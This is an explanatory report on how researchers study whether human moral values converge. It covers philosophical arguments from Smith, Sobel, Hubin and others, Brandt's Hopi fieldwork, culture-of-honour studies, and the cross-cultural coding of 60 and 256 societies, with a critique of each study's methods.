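# Empirical methods for studying whether human moral values converge

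## What it would mean for human values to converge

People disagree about capital punishment, abortion, euthanasia and eating meat, and whole societies have differed over slavery and infanticide. The dispute is about how deep these disagreements go. Perhaps most people care about much the same things and disagree because they believe different facts, live in different conditions or have not thought the matter through. Or perhaps some people care about fundamentally different things and would still disagree after any amount of information and discussion.

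Philosophers have asked whether human values converge mainly because the answer bears on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Agreement among careful inquirers about right and wrong would make morality look a little more like physics, while lasting disagreement would be something realists had to explain. The question also matters to some political philosophers, who hold that a government may coerce its citizens only on principles that all of them could reasonably accept, and to people who think about the distant future, who want to know whether better-informed descendants would share the same goals. Anthropologists, survey researchers, psychologists and computer scientists have all gathered relevant evidence, often while studying other questions.

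In this report, a basic value is something a person cares about for its own sake. Someone who wants a lower speed limit to save lives supports it because of both a basic value (human life) and a belief (slower traffic kills fewer people). Researchers usually observe only the support and have to infer the value and the belief, which causes most of the difficulty in this field.

### Three claims under one word

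The word "convergence" can mean three things. Present agreement is how similar people's moral values are now. Convergence over time is a decrease in the differences between people's or societies' values. Convergence under reflection is how similar people's values would become if everyone were better informed and had reasoned longer and more carefully. A good survey could in principle measure present agreement, and repeating it could measure convergence over time. Convergence under reflection concerns conditions that nobody has yet been in, so any evidence for it has to be indirect.

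Each kind of convergence can occur without the others. For example, people can largely agree now but disagree after learning more and reflecting. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, imagines two people who differ slightly over how steeply income tax should rise with income. Both then learn the relevant facts and look for general principles behind their preferences. One comes to want a radically egalitarian society and the other a laissez-faire one, so they disagree about tax far more than before. If their views had always been that close until then, their initial agreement also didn't come from their differences narrowing over time.

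Values can converge over time through causes that have little to do with reasons. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, gives the example of Scandinavia, which became Christian between the eighth and twelfth centuries. Conversion helped the Danes keep their autonomy under threat from the Germans, and the wealth of the Christians they met gave the nobility a further motive. An observer who compared Danish and German morals partway through might well have found the gap shrinking while many differences remained, but would have learned almost nothing about what either people would think on reflection.

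Hubin describes another pair of people, whose views converge only under reflection. They want opposite welfare policies because they hold false beliefs about what the policies do. Correcting those beliefs may end the disagreement. If nobody corrects them, the two will disagree as much in twenty years as they do today, even though their reflective views coincide.

All three claims also need to specify how detailed the agreement must be. Two people may both want to hear a particular Rolling Stones album very loud, or they may both just want to listen to music. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, calls the first kind of agreement thick and the second thin, and notes that people probably always share some thin agreement, since perhaps everyone wants to live a good life. Anyone who can choose the level of detail after seeing the data can therefore find convergence wherever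 they like. A finding that people everywhere value fairness, for example, is weak evidence of convergence until we know whether they would call the same arrangements fair.

### Radical disagreement and defusing explanations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) defines a radical disagreement as one that would persist in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope to achieve. The qualification about human inquirers is useful because, as Fitzpatrick notes in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014), conditions that demand something like omniscience leave real people unable to answer the question, while weak conditions make it obvious that plenty of disagreement would survive.

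A defusing explanation (often spelled "diffusing" in the literature) traces a moral disagreement to something other than basic values. Philosophers have mostly relied on five such explanations.

- Different factual beliefs. People may take opposite sides on the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Two cultures may treat their dead differently because they disagree about what happens after death.
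- Different circumstances. A group that permits killing only in extreme need may tolerate infanticide where food is desperately short, and a richer group with the same principle may forbid it. Each can be right about its own situation.
- Self-interest. People resist moral views that would cost them money or self-respect.
- Bias, which includes prejudice and a failure to imagine another person's position.
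- Too little reflection. Many people have never tried to fit their moral opinions into a consistent whole. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related point about the experts: moral reasoning free of religion is young, so it is early to despair of agreement.

Self-interest is probably the most powerful of these. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, illustrates it with Peter Singer and Peter Unger's claim that people in rich countries should give away almost all their money to relieve famine. Even if the claim were true, self-interest would explain why nearly everyone rejects it, since accepting it means either giving up most of one's belongings or admitting to being a terrible person. Enoch adds that moral opinions tend to line up with interests. It would be surprising, for example, if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it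 unobjectionable. This correlation also fits a rival account by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. On that account, people's way of life forms their values and does not just distort their judgment.

Philosophers dispute how much the five can explain between them. The realist Richard Boyd expected that agreement on non-moral matters would remove almost all disagreement about ordinary moral issues. Enoch, also a realist, finds this incredible and suggests that nobody would expect to convert a Nazi by teaching him the physiology of pain. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, also criticises the attempt to attribute many false moral beliefs to ignorance of the facts.

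### An empirical question that few studies address

Whether a dispute would survive better conditions depends on what the people in it believe, what they stand to gain and how they respond to argument. Philosophers cannot establish these facts by reflection alone, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the extent of radical disagreement as an empirical question. It also explains why there is so little direct evidence. Anthropologists and psychologists have documented much moral diversity but have seldom asked whether it would persist under better conditions. Philosophers have mostly argued about what would follow if much disagreement were radical, and some of their arguments require only that such disagreement be possible. Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi is one of the exceptions.

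Research on the "culture of honor" in the American South shows the gap. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied why white men there commit more argument-related homicides than white men elsewhere in the country. In one study, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, they sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant with a single conviction. In some letters he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, and in others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from southern employers were warmer towards the killer than those from northern employers, but replies to the thief did not differ by region.

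John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich later checked these data against the defusing explanations. They argued that northerners and southerners presumably agree on what counts as an insult, that a quick temper hardly serves anyone's economic interest, and that there is no sign that people in one region reason worse than those in the other. They tentatively concluded that the difference might well survive ideal conditions. But the letters measured sympathy, and a warm reply could come from believing that such a man is unlikely to offend again, or from being ready to forgive what one still thinks wrong. The letters also didn't prompt anyone to reflect. Fitzpatrick argues that this omission alone leaves the case open, since most everyday moral judgments are fast, automatic reactions.

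A study by Kaiping Peng, Doris, Stich and others came closer to the design the question requires. They gave Chinese and American undergraduates a story in which the authorities frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The Americans tended to say that the authorities had done wrong, and the Chinese that they had done right. The researchers also asked both groups factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant difference in the answers. This is evidence against explaining away the moral disagreement as a factual one, though only for this story. It doesn't rule out that the disagreement came from too little reflection. Fitzpatrick also notes that both groups apparently cared about individual liberty and social harmony but differed in how they traded one against the other.

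Researchers also disagree about what counts as a shortcoming, and better data would not settle the question. Many philosophers treat the influence of emotion on moral judgment as a distortion, while others think emotions help people see what matters. Anyone who calls a particular disagreement radical has already taken a side on such questions.

### Michael Smith's argument and David Sobel's objections

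The best-known argument that people would converge under reflection comes from Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith holds that a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want them to do it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options vividly and working their desires into a coherent, unified set. Smith claims that everyone who met these requirements would want the same things. This is a substantive claim, because the requirements don't specify any particular thing a person must end up wanting. He also makes the stronger claim that without such convergence nobody would have any reasons at all.

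Smith does not expect fully rational people to share tastes. One may like beer and another wine, yet both can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar with the good wine. According to Sobel, Smith's view still requires rational people to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share the ideals. Ideals here are standards people want to meet even in situations where they would no longer care about them. This requirement extends beyond morality, because people also hold personal ideals, such as dressing well whatever happens, that they do not expect of others.

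Smith's evidence is historical. He takes it as an observed fact that "moral argument tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows". He says the best explanation is that people who argue are gradually finding moral truths that are far from obvious but that reasoning alone can establish. On his account, such truths exist only if fully rational people would share the corresponding desires, so the record of agreement supports convergence under reflection. He adds that some moral agreement is entrenched too, that argument helped to settle past disputes that once looked just as entrenched as current ones, such as the dispute over slavery, and that poor reasoning visibly sustains some current disputes.

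The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by arguing that doubts about his view would apply equally to beliefs about what one can know by reason alone. Two people could start with very different beliefs of that kind and each arrive at a coherent set, yet few conclude that there is no common answer for them to find. The parallel gives sceptics a reason to explain how desires differ from such beliefs, but it is not evidence that desires converge.

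Sobel rejects both of Smith's claims. He argues that if reasons required universal convergence, then without it a person would have no reason to avoid pain or to pick the ice cream they like, which is hard to believe. His objection to the historical argument matters more here. Much of the moral argument that produced consensus was factually and logically poor, its audience was in no position to object, the parties already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, or the speaker was persuasive for reasons other than being right. Agreement reached in these ways is no evidence of what rational people would agree on. Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different cultures converged for the right reasons. Sobel also sees a tension in Smith sharing Parfit's hope for an ethics free of religion, because much past moral agreement rested on religious authority and so cannot be a sample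 of what free reasoning would produce.

Hassan describes social mechanisms that could make moral opinions converge. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their estimates of the movement differed at first but drew together once they had to report them to the group, plausibly because nobody wanted to stand out. Taxes on religious minorities and rewards for converts can likewise bring moral opinions together over generations. Michael Huemer, who has defended a more recent version of the historical argument, thinks such causes are too piecemeal. Opinion on slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage has moved in the same liberal direction across much of the world, which he thinks would be a large coincidence if the causes were unrelated. Hassan answers that a single social mechanism could produce a broad trend. For example, equality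 might keep spreading because most people are safer under it. He does not claim to know which mechanism is right, and quotes Shaun Nichols's complaint that there are too many good explanations and too little historical evidence to choose between them.

Smith has since given up this part of the argument. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, describes two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who each examine the other's premises and reject them on grounds they find satisfactory. One ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, and the other believes in duties that people could justify to one another. We would have to know whose premises deserve belief to say which of them reasons ideally, but convergence among ideal reasoners was supposed to settle that. Smith now defends a narrower thesis, that all ideal agents would want everyone to have help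 in developing their abilities and would want not to interfere with others. He derives it from the nature of agency, without appealing to history.

Smith's failure does not settle the question about human beings. His theory needed convergence among all possible rational creatures, however strange their starting desires. Hubin observes that humans might converge because they start with similar desires, or because they are inclined to seek consensus. Either would be useless to Smith, and either could still produce convergence under reflection among humans. (Hubin is pessimistic about that as well.)

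### Why present agreement is weak evidence about reflection

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that the amount people already agree on is no better a guide than the historical record to whether their values would converge. They accept that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy, and that some apparent moral disputes are really about facts. But they have three main reasons for doubting that this agreement would last.

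People can agree on means while differing in their ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences do will both want to cure diseases, because illness is bad on either view. If they had far more power to shape lives, they would disagree about how to use it. The first might aim for uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second could regard as a loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the two to people whose ranked lists of improvements match at the top but differ further down.

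Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. People with unusual moral views lose friends and trading partners, and those who conform outwardly tend to come to believe what they profess. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A survey today would record this as a sincere opinion. Mormons might still hold it after reflection, but because it began in coercion, their agreement is not evidence of what independent thinkers would conclude. Moorhouse and MacAskill are similarly cautious about convergence over time, including the shift towards secular and self-expressive values in the World Values Survey. That shift may reflect one contingent wave of liberalism or the demands of a post-industrial economy.

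The remaining reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot and each go ten metres can be at most twenty metres apart, but if they walk a hundred miles, even slightly different headings will leave them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which each step depends partly on chance, so views that begin close together spread out.

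The random-walk picture is persuasive only if nothing pulls people back together, and such a pull would be hard to detect early on. Suppose two people start with the same view on a one-dimensional scale, and each step of reflection moves each of them at random by a typical distance of 1. With no pull, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between them after *n* steps is √(2*n*), which is 2.0 after two steps and about 14 after a hundred. If each step also moves each person 10 per cent of the way towards some common point, the typical distance is 1.9 after two steps and levels off at about 3.2. Observers who saw only the first two steps could hardly tell whether people would keep diverging or stay fairly close. The random walk is therefore a reason to distrust present agreement as evidence of convergence, but it leaves open whether reflection drives people apart.

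One source of the random element, Hubin argues, is that the same set of desires could be systematised in two equally coherent ways, much as different theories can fit the same observations. A single person might then reach different values by different routes without making any mistake. The result may also depend on the idealisation procedure, the specified way of improving someone's information and reasoning. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no neutral answer to how much weight this procedure should give a person's initial intuitions.

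### One policy, two people and the identification problem

People can share a value and still reach opposite verdicts. Enoch mentions two people who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about which of two switches to press, because each thinks a different switch would save more.

Nadia and Tom are voting on a bill to legalise assisted dying. Both think it is good when a dying person gets the death they want, and bad when relatives pressure someone into dying. Each has a belief about how many people the law would help for every person who dies under pressure. Each also has a value, which is how many people the law would have to help to make up for one such death. Each votes yes if the first number is higher than the second.

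| | Nadia believes / requires | Tom believes / requires | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values, same verdict | 20 / 5 | 100 / 50 | Yes, yes |
| Same value, opposite verdicts | 50 / 20 | 10 / 20 | Yes, no |
| Different values, opposite verdicts | 30 / 5 | 30 / 50 | Yes, no |

Suppose good evidence then shows that the true figure is 30. If Nadia and Tom had voted the same way despite holding different values, Tom switches to no and they now disagree. If they had voted differently despite holding the same value, Tom switches to yes and they now agree. If they already had the right figure and differed only in what they required, their votes stay split. The last two cases looked identical before the evidence arrived because both were split votes, but the first split came from a disagreement about the facts and the second from a difference in values.

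This is an instance of the identification problem, in which several explanations fit the same data equally well. Each vote is one observation that depends on two unknowns, so more votes on the same bill do not help. A researcher needs a different kind of observation. They can ask Nadia and Tom what they believe, or tell them to assume a figure and vary it until each changes sides, which reveals the figure each requires.

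Even then, the difference the researcher has measured may not be a difference in basic values, because the same defusing explanations could apply to it. Tom's 50 may be a basic value, or it may rest on a belief that God forbids suicide. He may be an old man who distrusts his heirs, or he may never have thought about the number before someone asked. And some people have no such number, because they think it wrong to help anyone die, however many would benefit.

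Beliefs and values can be hard to tell apart. Nadia and Tom might watch the same family conversation and disagree about whether it amounted to pressure, since calling it pressure both describes and condemns it. Doris and his colleagues raise this difficulty about the word "insult" in the southern studies. When a term mixes fact and evaluation, it is very hard to say how much of a disagreement is factual. Enoch is confident that factual mistakes don't fully explain moral disagreement, but he concedes that this is very hard to support with evidence, because someone first has to interpret each dispute and decide what it is about.

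## Fieldwork and the ethnographic record

An ethnographer lives with a community, often for a year or more, learns its language and writes down how its members live and what they think. Ethnographers can get around the identification problem by asking about the beliefs behind a moral judgment when they hear it, but few have done so systematically. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Brandt decided to do his own fieldwork because, he complained, anthropologists described foreign moral codes without recording enough about people's religious and other factual beliefs to explain the differences.

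### Brandt's study of the Hopi

Brandt was interested in convergence under reflection. He used the term "qualified attitudes" for the attitudes a person would have under favourable conditions. *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich 2012) lists three of these conditions: the person is impartial, fully and vividly aware of the relevant facts, and not in an abnormal state of mind such as exhaustion or depression. Brandt thought that if two people's qualified attitudes differed, a moral judgment could be justified for one of them and the opposite judgment for the other.

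Richard Brandt went to the Hopi, a people of the American Southwest, to look for moral differences from white Americans that factual beliefs could not explain. His main example is the treatment of animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them as pets on a string, but the play was rough and the birds seldom lived long. "Sometimes they get tired and die," one informant told him. "Nobody objects to this."

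Brandt then looked for a factual belief that would explain this tolerance. If the Hopi had thought that birds feel no pain, they could have condemned cruelty without seeing any here. But his informants believed that animals do feel pain, and they did not think that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. They also seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did, which we would expect to make them more protective. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that ethnography is too uncertain to allow much confidence.

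Brandt had to deal with a difficulty that the psychologist Karl Duncker had described in 1939. Duncker argued that people judge an act by what it means in their situation, so two societies can share the same values and still judge the same outward behaviour differently. One of his examples is lending money at interest. If most borrowers are poor people who need to eat, a lender who charges interest is profiting from their distress, but if most are merchants financing a venture, the lender is taking a share of the gains. A society that condemns interest in the first setting and one that accepts it in the second may hold the same values. Brandt therefore had to show that tying up a bird was the same act for the Hopi as for white Americans, and his questions about pain and the afterlife were part of that attempt.

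The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that nobody can rule out every factual difference behind a moral disagreement. What a practice means to people depends on a large and open-ended set of beliefs, which a researcher has to interpret before comparing them with anyone else's. However many factual differences Brandt excluded, another might remain. Moody-Adams also objects to treating a culture as if it had a single view. Members of any society argue about its practices, so a researcher cannot establish what the Hopi as a whole think by interviewing a few of them.

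Her objection shows that Brandt did not prove his conclusion, but it does not refute it. No empirical study excludes every alternative, and Brandt did exclude the two or three most obvious ones. But nobody has a list of all the beliefs that could matter, so it is hard to say what share of the alternatives he excluded. The objection also applies to agreement. Two societies that both condemn an act may be condemning it under different descriptions, and an ethnographer would have just as much trouble ruling that out.

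Brandt's evidence also has a narrower gap. His own conditions require vivid awareness of the facts, but a person can believe that a bird is in pain without picturing what that is like. Asking informants about their beliefs could not reveal how they would feel after imagining it. "Nobody objects" is also a weaker report than "people think the practice is fine". Plenty of white Americans eat meat from badly treated animals without objecting, and many would still say, if asked, that the suffering matters.

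### The culture of honour in the American South

Comparing two groups within one country removes some of these obstacles, since the groups share a language and much of their picture of the world. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on white Americans in the North and the South has this advantage. They trace the southern "culture of honor" to livestock. Herds, unlike fields, can be stolen, so where the state is weak a herder protects his wealth with a reputation for answering any slight with violence. Many white settlers in the South came from herding regions of Britain. Nisbett and Cohen argue that the attitude has survived even though few southerners now live by herding and the police are widely available.

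They drew on several kinds of evidence besides the letters to employers. Homicide rates among southern whites are higher in areas suited to herding than in areas suited to farming. White southern men have a higher rate of killings in arguments, but not of killings during robberies and other felonies. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" after various affronts, and to say that a man who did not respond violently was "not much of a man". Southern laws also give people more freedom to use violence to defend themselves and their property.

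In the laboratory study, white male students from both regions came to the University of Michigan believing that the researchers would measure their blood sugar from saliva samples. After giving a first sample, each student walked down a narrow corridor where a man was pretending to file papers. The man acted annoyed, bumped into the student and called him an "asshole". The researchers then took another sample. Cohen, Nisbett and their colleagues reported in 1996 that cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, had risen by 79 per cent in the insulted southerners and 33 per cent in the insulted northerners. Testosterone, which is associated with aggression, had risen by 12 and 6 per cent respectively.

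These results differ in how much they reveal about moral judgment. The hormone results show that the insult affected southerners more, but a man can be furious and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The letters could reflect forgiveness alone. Fitzpatrick says that Brian Leiter, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser all question whether the two regions differ in anything more than forgiveness or the degree to which people find violence permissible. The survey questions partly answer this doubt because they were directly about justification, though a difference in who says "extremely justified" could still be one of degree.

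Doris and Stich go through Brandt's conditions to defend their view that the regional difference is a candidate for radical disagreement. They take impartiality to mean, roughly, being willing to make the same judgment about anyone in similar circumstances. The southern employers seem to have met this standard, because the man they sympathised with was a stranger from Michigan. On the facts, Doris and Stich presume that northerners and southerners would agree about what happened in each incident. They add that these two groups have far more in common than, say, Parisians and the Yanomamö of the Amazon. If northerners and southerners would not converge, there is little reason to expect groups that are further apart to do so.

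The weak point is the presumption about the facts, because people who agree about an incident could still disagree about what is likely to happen afterwards. A man who believes that anyone who lets an insult pass will soon suffer worse has a reason to retaliate that most northerners could understand. According to the herding explanation, this belief was once true. Southerners might still hold it, and a survey could test this by asking southerners and northerners how often an unanswered insult leads to further trouble.

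Fitzpatrick's reply, that these are automatic judgments untested by reflection, relies on a theory that Stich himself developed with the philosopher Chandra Sripada. On this theory, children unconsciously pick up the norms of the people around them and later judge by those norms without direct access to them. If the theory is right, northerners and southerners differ because they absorbed different norms, and few have examined those norms. Many realists think that moral inquiry means adjusting one's judgments about cases, general principles and other beliefs until they all fit together, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The survey answers and letters record the judgments people would bring to this process, so they are not evidence of what people would believe after it.

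Stich thinks reflection would mostly tidy up the norms people started with, so people with different upbringings would end in different places. Fitzpatrick offers realists three replies. A coherent outlook requires more than an absence of contradictions, so reaching one might force large revisions. Scientific and philosophical beliefs might constrain moral ones in unexpected ways. And reflection could include experiences that change minds, such as getting to know people with a different outlook. He doesn't claim that any of this would produce convergence. He thinks nobody has described reflective equilibrium precisely enough to predict its results, and he concedes that people pressed to defend a moral reaction often just look for supporting reasons and stop when they run out.

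Fitzpatrick is right that the southern evidence leaves the question open. The norm outlived herding, which supports his view a little, since people might reject a rule on reflection if it has lost its use. But southerners would also have kept the rule if they had come to value honour for its own sake. Interviewers could help distinguish these explanations by taking people through the history of the norm and then asking whether they still endorse it.

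Fitzpatrick applies the same reasoning to moral agreement, which may also come from norms that people absorbed without reflection. This matters for the largest ethnographic studies of morality, because their main finding is agreement.

### Coding the records of 60 societies

Close study of one or two communities cannot establish how common a value is, so researchers use archives such as the Human Relations Area Files, which hold thousands of ethnographies indexed paragraph by paragraph. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used this archive to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which are situations in which everyone can gain by working together or by settling conflicts without a fight. They derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory and predicted that people in every culture would consider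 all seven morally good.

Curry and colleagues used a set of 60 societies that the archive's compilers had drawn from six regions of the world. To qualify, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and an ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected every paragraph the archive's indexers had filed under "Ethics" or "Norms". They also searched for paragraphs that combined a moral word, such as "duty", "praise" or "blame", with a word for one of the behaviours, such as "loyalty", "revenge" or "steal". This gave them 3,460 different paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

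Two of the researchers read all the paragraphs and decided whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They marked 1,426 as relevant, and a third coder who did not know the hypothesis then coded those. The third coder agreed only moderately with them, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for property, at 0.75. It was lowest for dividing disputed resources, at 0.14, because the third coder had counted every kind of sharing. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. All the disagreements were about whether a paragraph counted as evidence, not whether it presented the behaviour as good or bad.

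In the end 761 paragraphs contained usable evidence. Some mentioned more than one behaviour, so there were 962 observations. Of these, 961 were positive, which gives the paper's figure of 99.9 per cent.

| Behaviour | Examples from the coding rules | Positive observations | Societies with evidence (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | Caring for a frail relative; avenging a relative's death | 214 | 47 |
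| Helping one's group | Adopting local conventions; going to war to defend the group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour; taking revenge; forgiving people who apologise | 151 | 43 |
| Bravery | Courage in battle; enduring pain | 101 | 32 |
| Respect for superiors | Obedience; proper forms of address | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | Equal shares; shares according to contribution | 17 | 9 |
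| Respecting property | Not stealing, at least from one's own group | 218 | 54 |

The single negative observation comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people who stole openly from others because it showed that the thief did not fear them. But according to seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk valued respect for property, so Curry and colleagues found no society that on balance condemned any of the seven behaviours.

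The 99.9 per cent is a share of the passages in which an ethnographer had recorded a moral attitude to one of these behaviours, not a share of societies or people. Sixty societies and seven behaviours make 420 pairs, and the researchers found evidence for 264 of them, or 63 per cent. For the Somali and the Khasi, they found evidence of only one behaviour each. The result is still informative, because the researchers could have found a society that despised bravery or thought it wrong to help relatives, and they did not. This counts against the most extreme relativism, which holds that societies might judge any behaviour to be good or bad.

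### Machine reading of 256 societies

Hand-coding takes so long that Curry and colleagues left most of the archive unread. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the study. They compiled a list of words for each of the seven values from their own suggestions and those of five colleagues, then added related words from a lexical database. The list for family includes "clan" and "cousinly". They then ran a program on all 9,653 paragraphs filed under "Ethics", which cover 256 societies, to calculate what percentage of the words in each paragraph came from each list.

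The team checked the program against the earlier hand-coding, using 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies. Human coders had found the family value in 138 of these. The program correctly identified 110 of them but also flagged 469 others, so about four in five of its positive results were false. It classified 80 per cent of paragraphs correctly, but marking the value as absent from every paragraph would have been correct 94 per cent of the time. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 across the seven values.

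These errors inflate the results for whole societies. The program detected fairness in 58 per cent of the original 60 societies, where human coders had found it in 15 per cent. For all 256 societies, its estimates range from 47 per cent for fairness to 90 per cent for group loyalty. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overestimation but argue that it should be about equal in the original and added societies. They infer that the seven values are about as common in the added societies as in the original ones. The program's estimates were lower for the added societies on all seven values, although thinner records could explain that.

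The team also concluded that moral vocabulary varies only slightly between regions, since region explained less than 6 per cent of the variation for any value. But paragraphs differ so much that only a very large regional difference could explain much of the variation. Words for heroism, for example, made up 0.91 per cent of the text on European societies and 0.27 per cent of the text on North American ones. This threefold difference could reflect either the societies or the people who wrote about them.

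A larger problem is that word counts measure only a paragraph's topic. A passage full of words like "clan" and "ownership" scores highly whether the people in it approve of these things or resent them. The machine reading is therefore some evidence that the seven topics come up in moral contexts around the world, but it does not repeat the test that produced the 99.9 per cent figure.

The study's most useful result may be the apparent exceptions the team found when reading some of the flagged passages. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and that their heroes are healers. Among the Pashtun, adults encourage children to steal from other houses and from each other, and admire daring theft by young men. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in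 such cases one cooperative value competes with another, as when a theft displays courage. This explanation fits the Bedouin and perhaps the Pashtun, but it fits the !Kung less well because the passage describes a missing value, though the !Kung may well admire other kinds of courage.

### From "judged good" to shared values

Inferring from these findings that humanity shares seven moral values requires assuming that ethnographers' records are representative, but ethnographers did not set out to record attitudes to seven kinds of cooperation. Curry and colleagues found that the more paragraphs the archive held on a society, the more of the seven values they observed there (a correlation of 0.43). They infer that fuller records would have revealed the values in more places. This is likely, but fuller records might also have revealed more exceptions.

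The vocabulary of the sources also favours a positive result. The coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as evidence of approval. Words such as "betray", "cheat" and "coward" imply disapproval. If a people thought it sensible to run away from a battle, a sympathetic ethnographer would probably not call them cowards, and a search for "coward" would miss the passage. Ethnographers can also contradict one another. Alfano and colleagues quote one who wrote that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, and another who wrote that they regard help as free and recognise no moral obligation to return it.

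Another assumption is that the societies are separate pieces of evidence. Societies with common ancestors or neighbours are not independent, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. This is known as Galton's problem. Ten villages that all learned their property rules from the same missionaries are closer to one observation than to ten. The compilers of the 60-society sample spread it across the world to reduce this problem, but Curry and colleagues accept that it remains.

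If researchers examine *n* independent, randomly chosen societies and find none that condemns a certain behaviour, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) of all societies condemn it. This gives a rough limit of 5 per cent for property, with evidence from 54 societies, and 28 per cent for dividing disputed resources, with evidence from nine. If shared history meant that the 54 societies provided only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the limit for property would rise to about 14 per cent. These particular societies still agree, but their shared history, known as Galton's problem, weakens inferences about other societies. It also makes it harder to argue that many peoples reached the same values separately, which is the kind of agreement that would be evidence of convergence under reflection.

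The seven categories are so broad that even a perfect sample would not show what the societies agree about. Adopting local conventions counts as helping the group, so two societies with opposite conventions count as agreeing if each expects its members to conform. Revenge and forgiveness both count as reciprocity, but societies were divided on revenge itself, which 48 of 80 prescribed in an older set of codes that Curry and colleagues list in their supplement. Respect for property was nearly universal, but societies varied in who could own what. Some allowed people to own other people, so a society that protects slaveholders and one that forbids slavery can both count as respecting property.

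*Current Anthropology* published the study with four commentaries. The economist Herbert Gintis welcomed the findings as support for his account of how human cooperation evolved. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban were more critical, and one of their examples shows how a broad category can conceal a dispute. In an experiment, one player did three times as much work as another and then chose how to divide their joint earnings. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. Both count as fairness under the study's coding rules. Curry and colleagues replied that their theory predicts this, since people will prefer whichever form of cooperation benefits them most. The reply may save the theory, but it means accepting that people who all value fairness can want incompatible things.

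Societies can also share values but rank them differently. The researchers recorded only whether a value was present, so they could not measure how strongly people held it or what they would give up for it. From reading the sources, they had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that some demanded revenge where others put the peace of the group first. The philosopher David Wong pointed out in his commentary that such conflicts divide people within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right even against his father. Wong doubts that every serious conflict like this has one correct resolution.

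Curry and colleagues expect the rankings to depend on circumstances. They predict that people who rely mostly on relatives will put family first, and that people who trade with strangers will care more about fairness. If that is right, differences in ranking need not reflect fundamental moral disagreement, because the same people would rank the values differently if they lived differently. The study could not test this. Researchers would have to measure both rankings and living conditions, then check whether rankings change when conditions do. Wong suspects that living conditions would not explain all the variation, because practices can also become common through historical accident, regardless of how well they work.

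Choosing cooperation as the subject also makes agreement more likely. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people everywhere moralise sex, the treatment of the dead and unprovoked violence, none of which is on the list. Smith and Kurzban added the Indian prohibition on killing cows and the widespread ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both sides want. Curry and colleagues answered that much of sexual morality may be about cooperation between partners, and that Hindus may protect cows because they see them as family. These are hypotheses for later work, and with enough ingenuity one could probably interpret almost any rule as cooperative. The evidence suggests that the level of agreement depends on the subject. In a reanalysis of survey data from about 90 countries that Curry and colleagues summarise, country accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to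 matters such as lying, but 22 per cent for matters such as homosexuality.

Bloom also asked what would count against the theory, and mentioned utilitarians who give family ties no special moral weight and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such views in the 60 societies and found none, so these people are outliers. That is a fair answer about present agreement but a less satisfying one about convergence under reflection, because utilitarians usually reach their view of family ties by thinking about the question, which most members of the 60 societies probably never had occasion to do.

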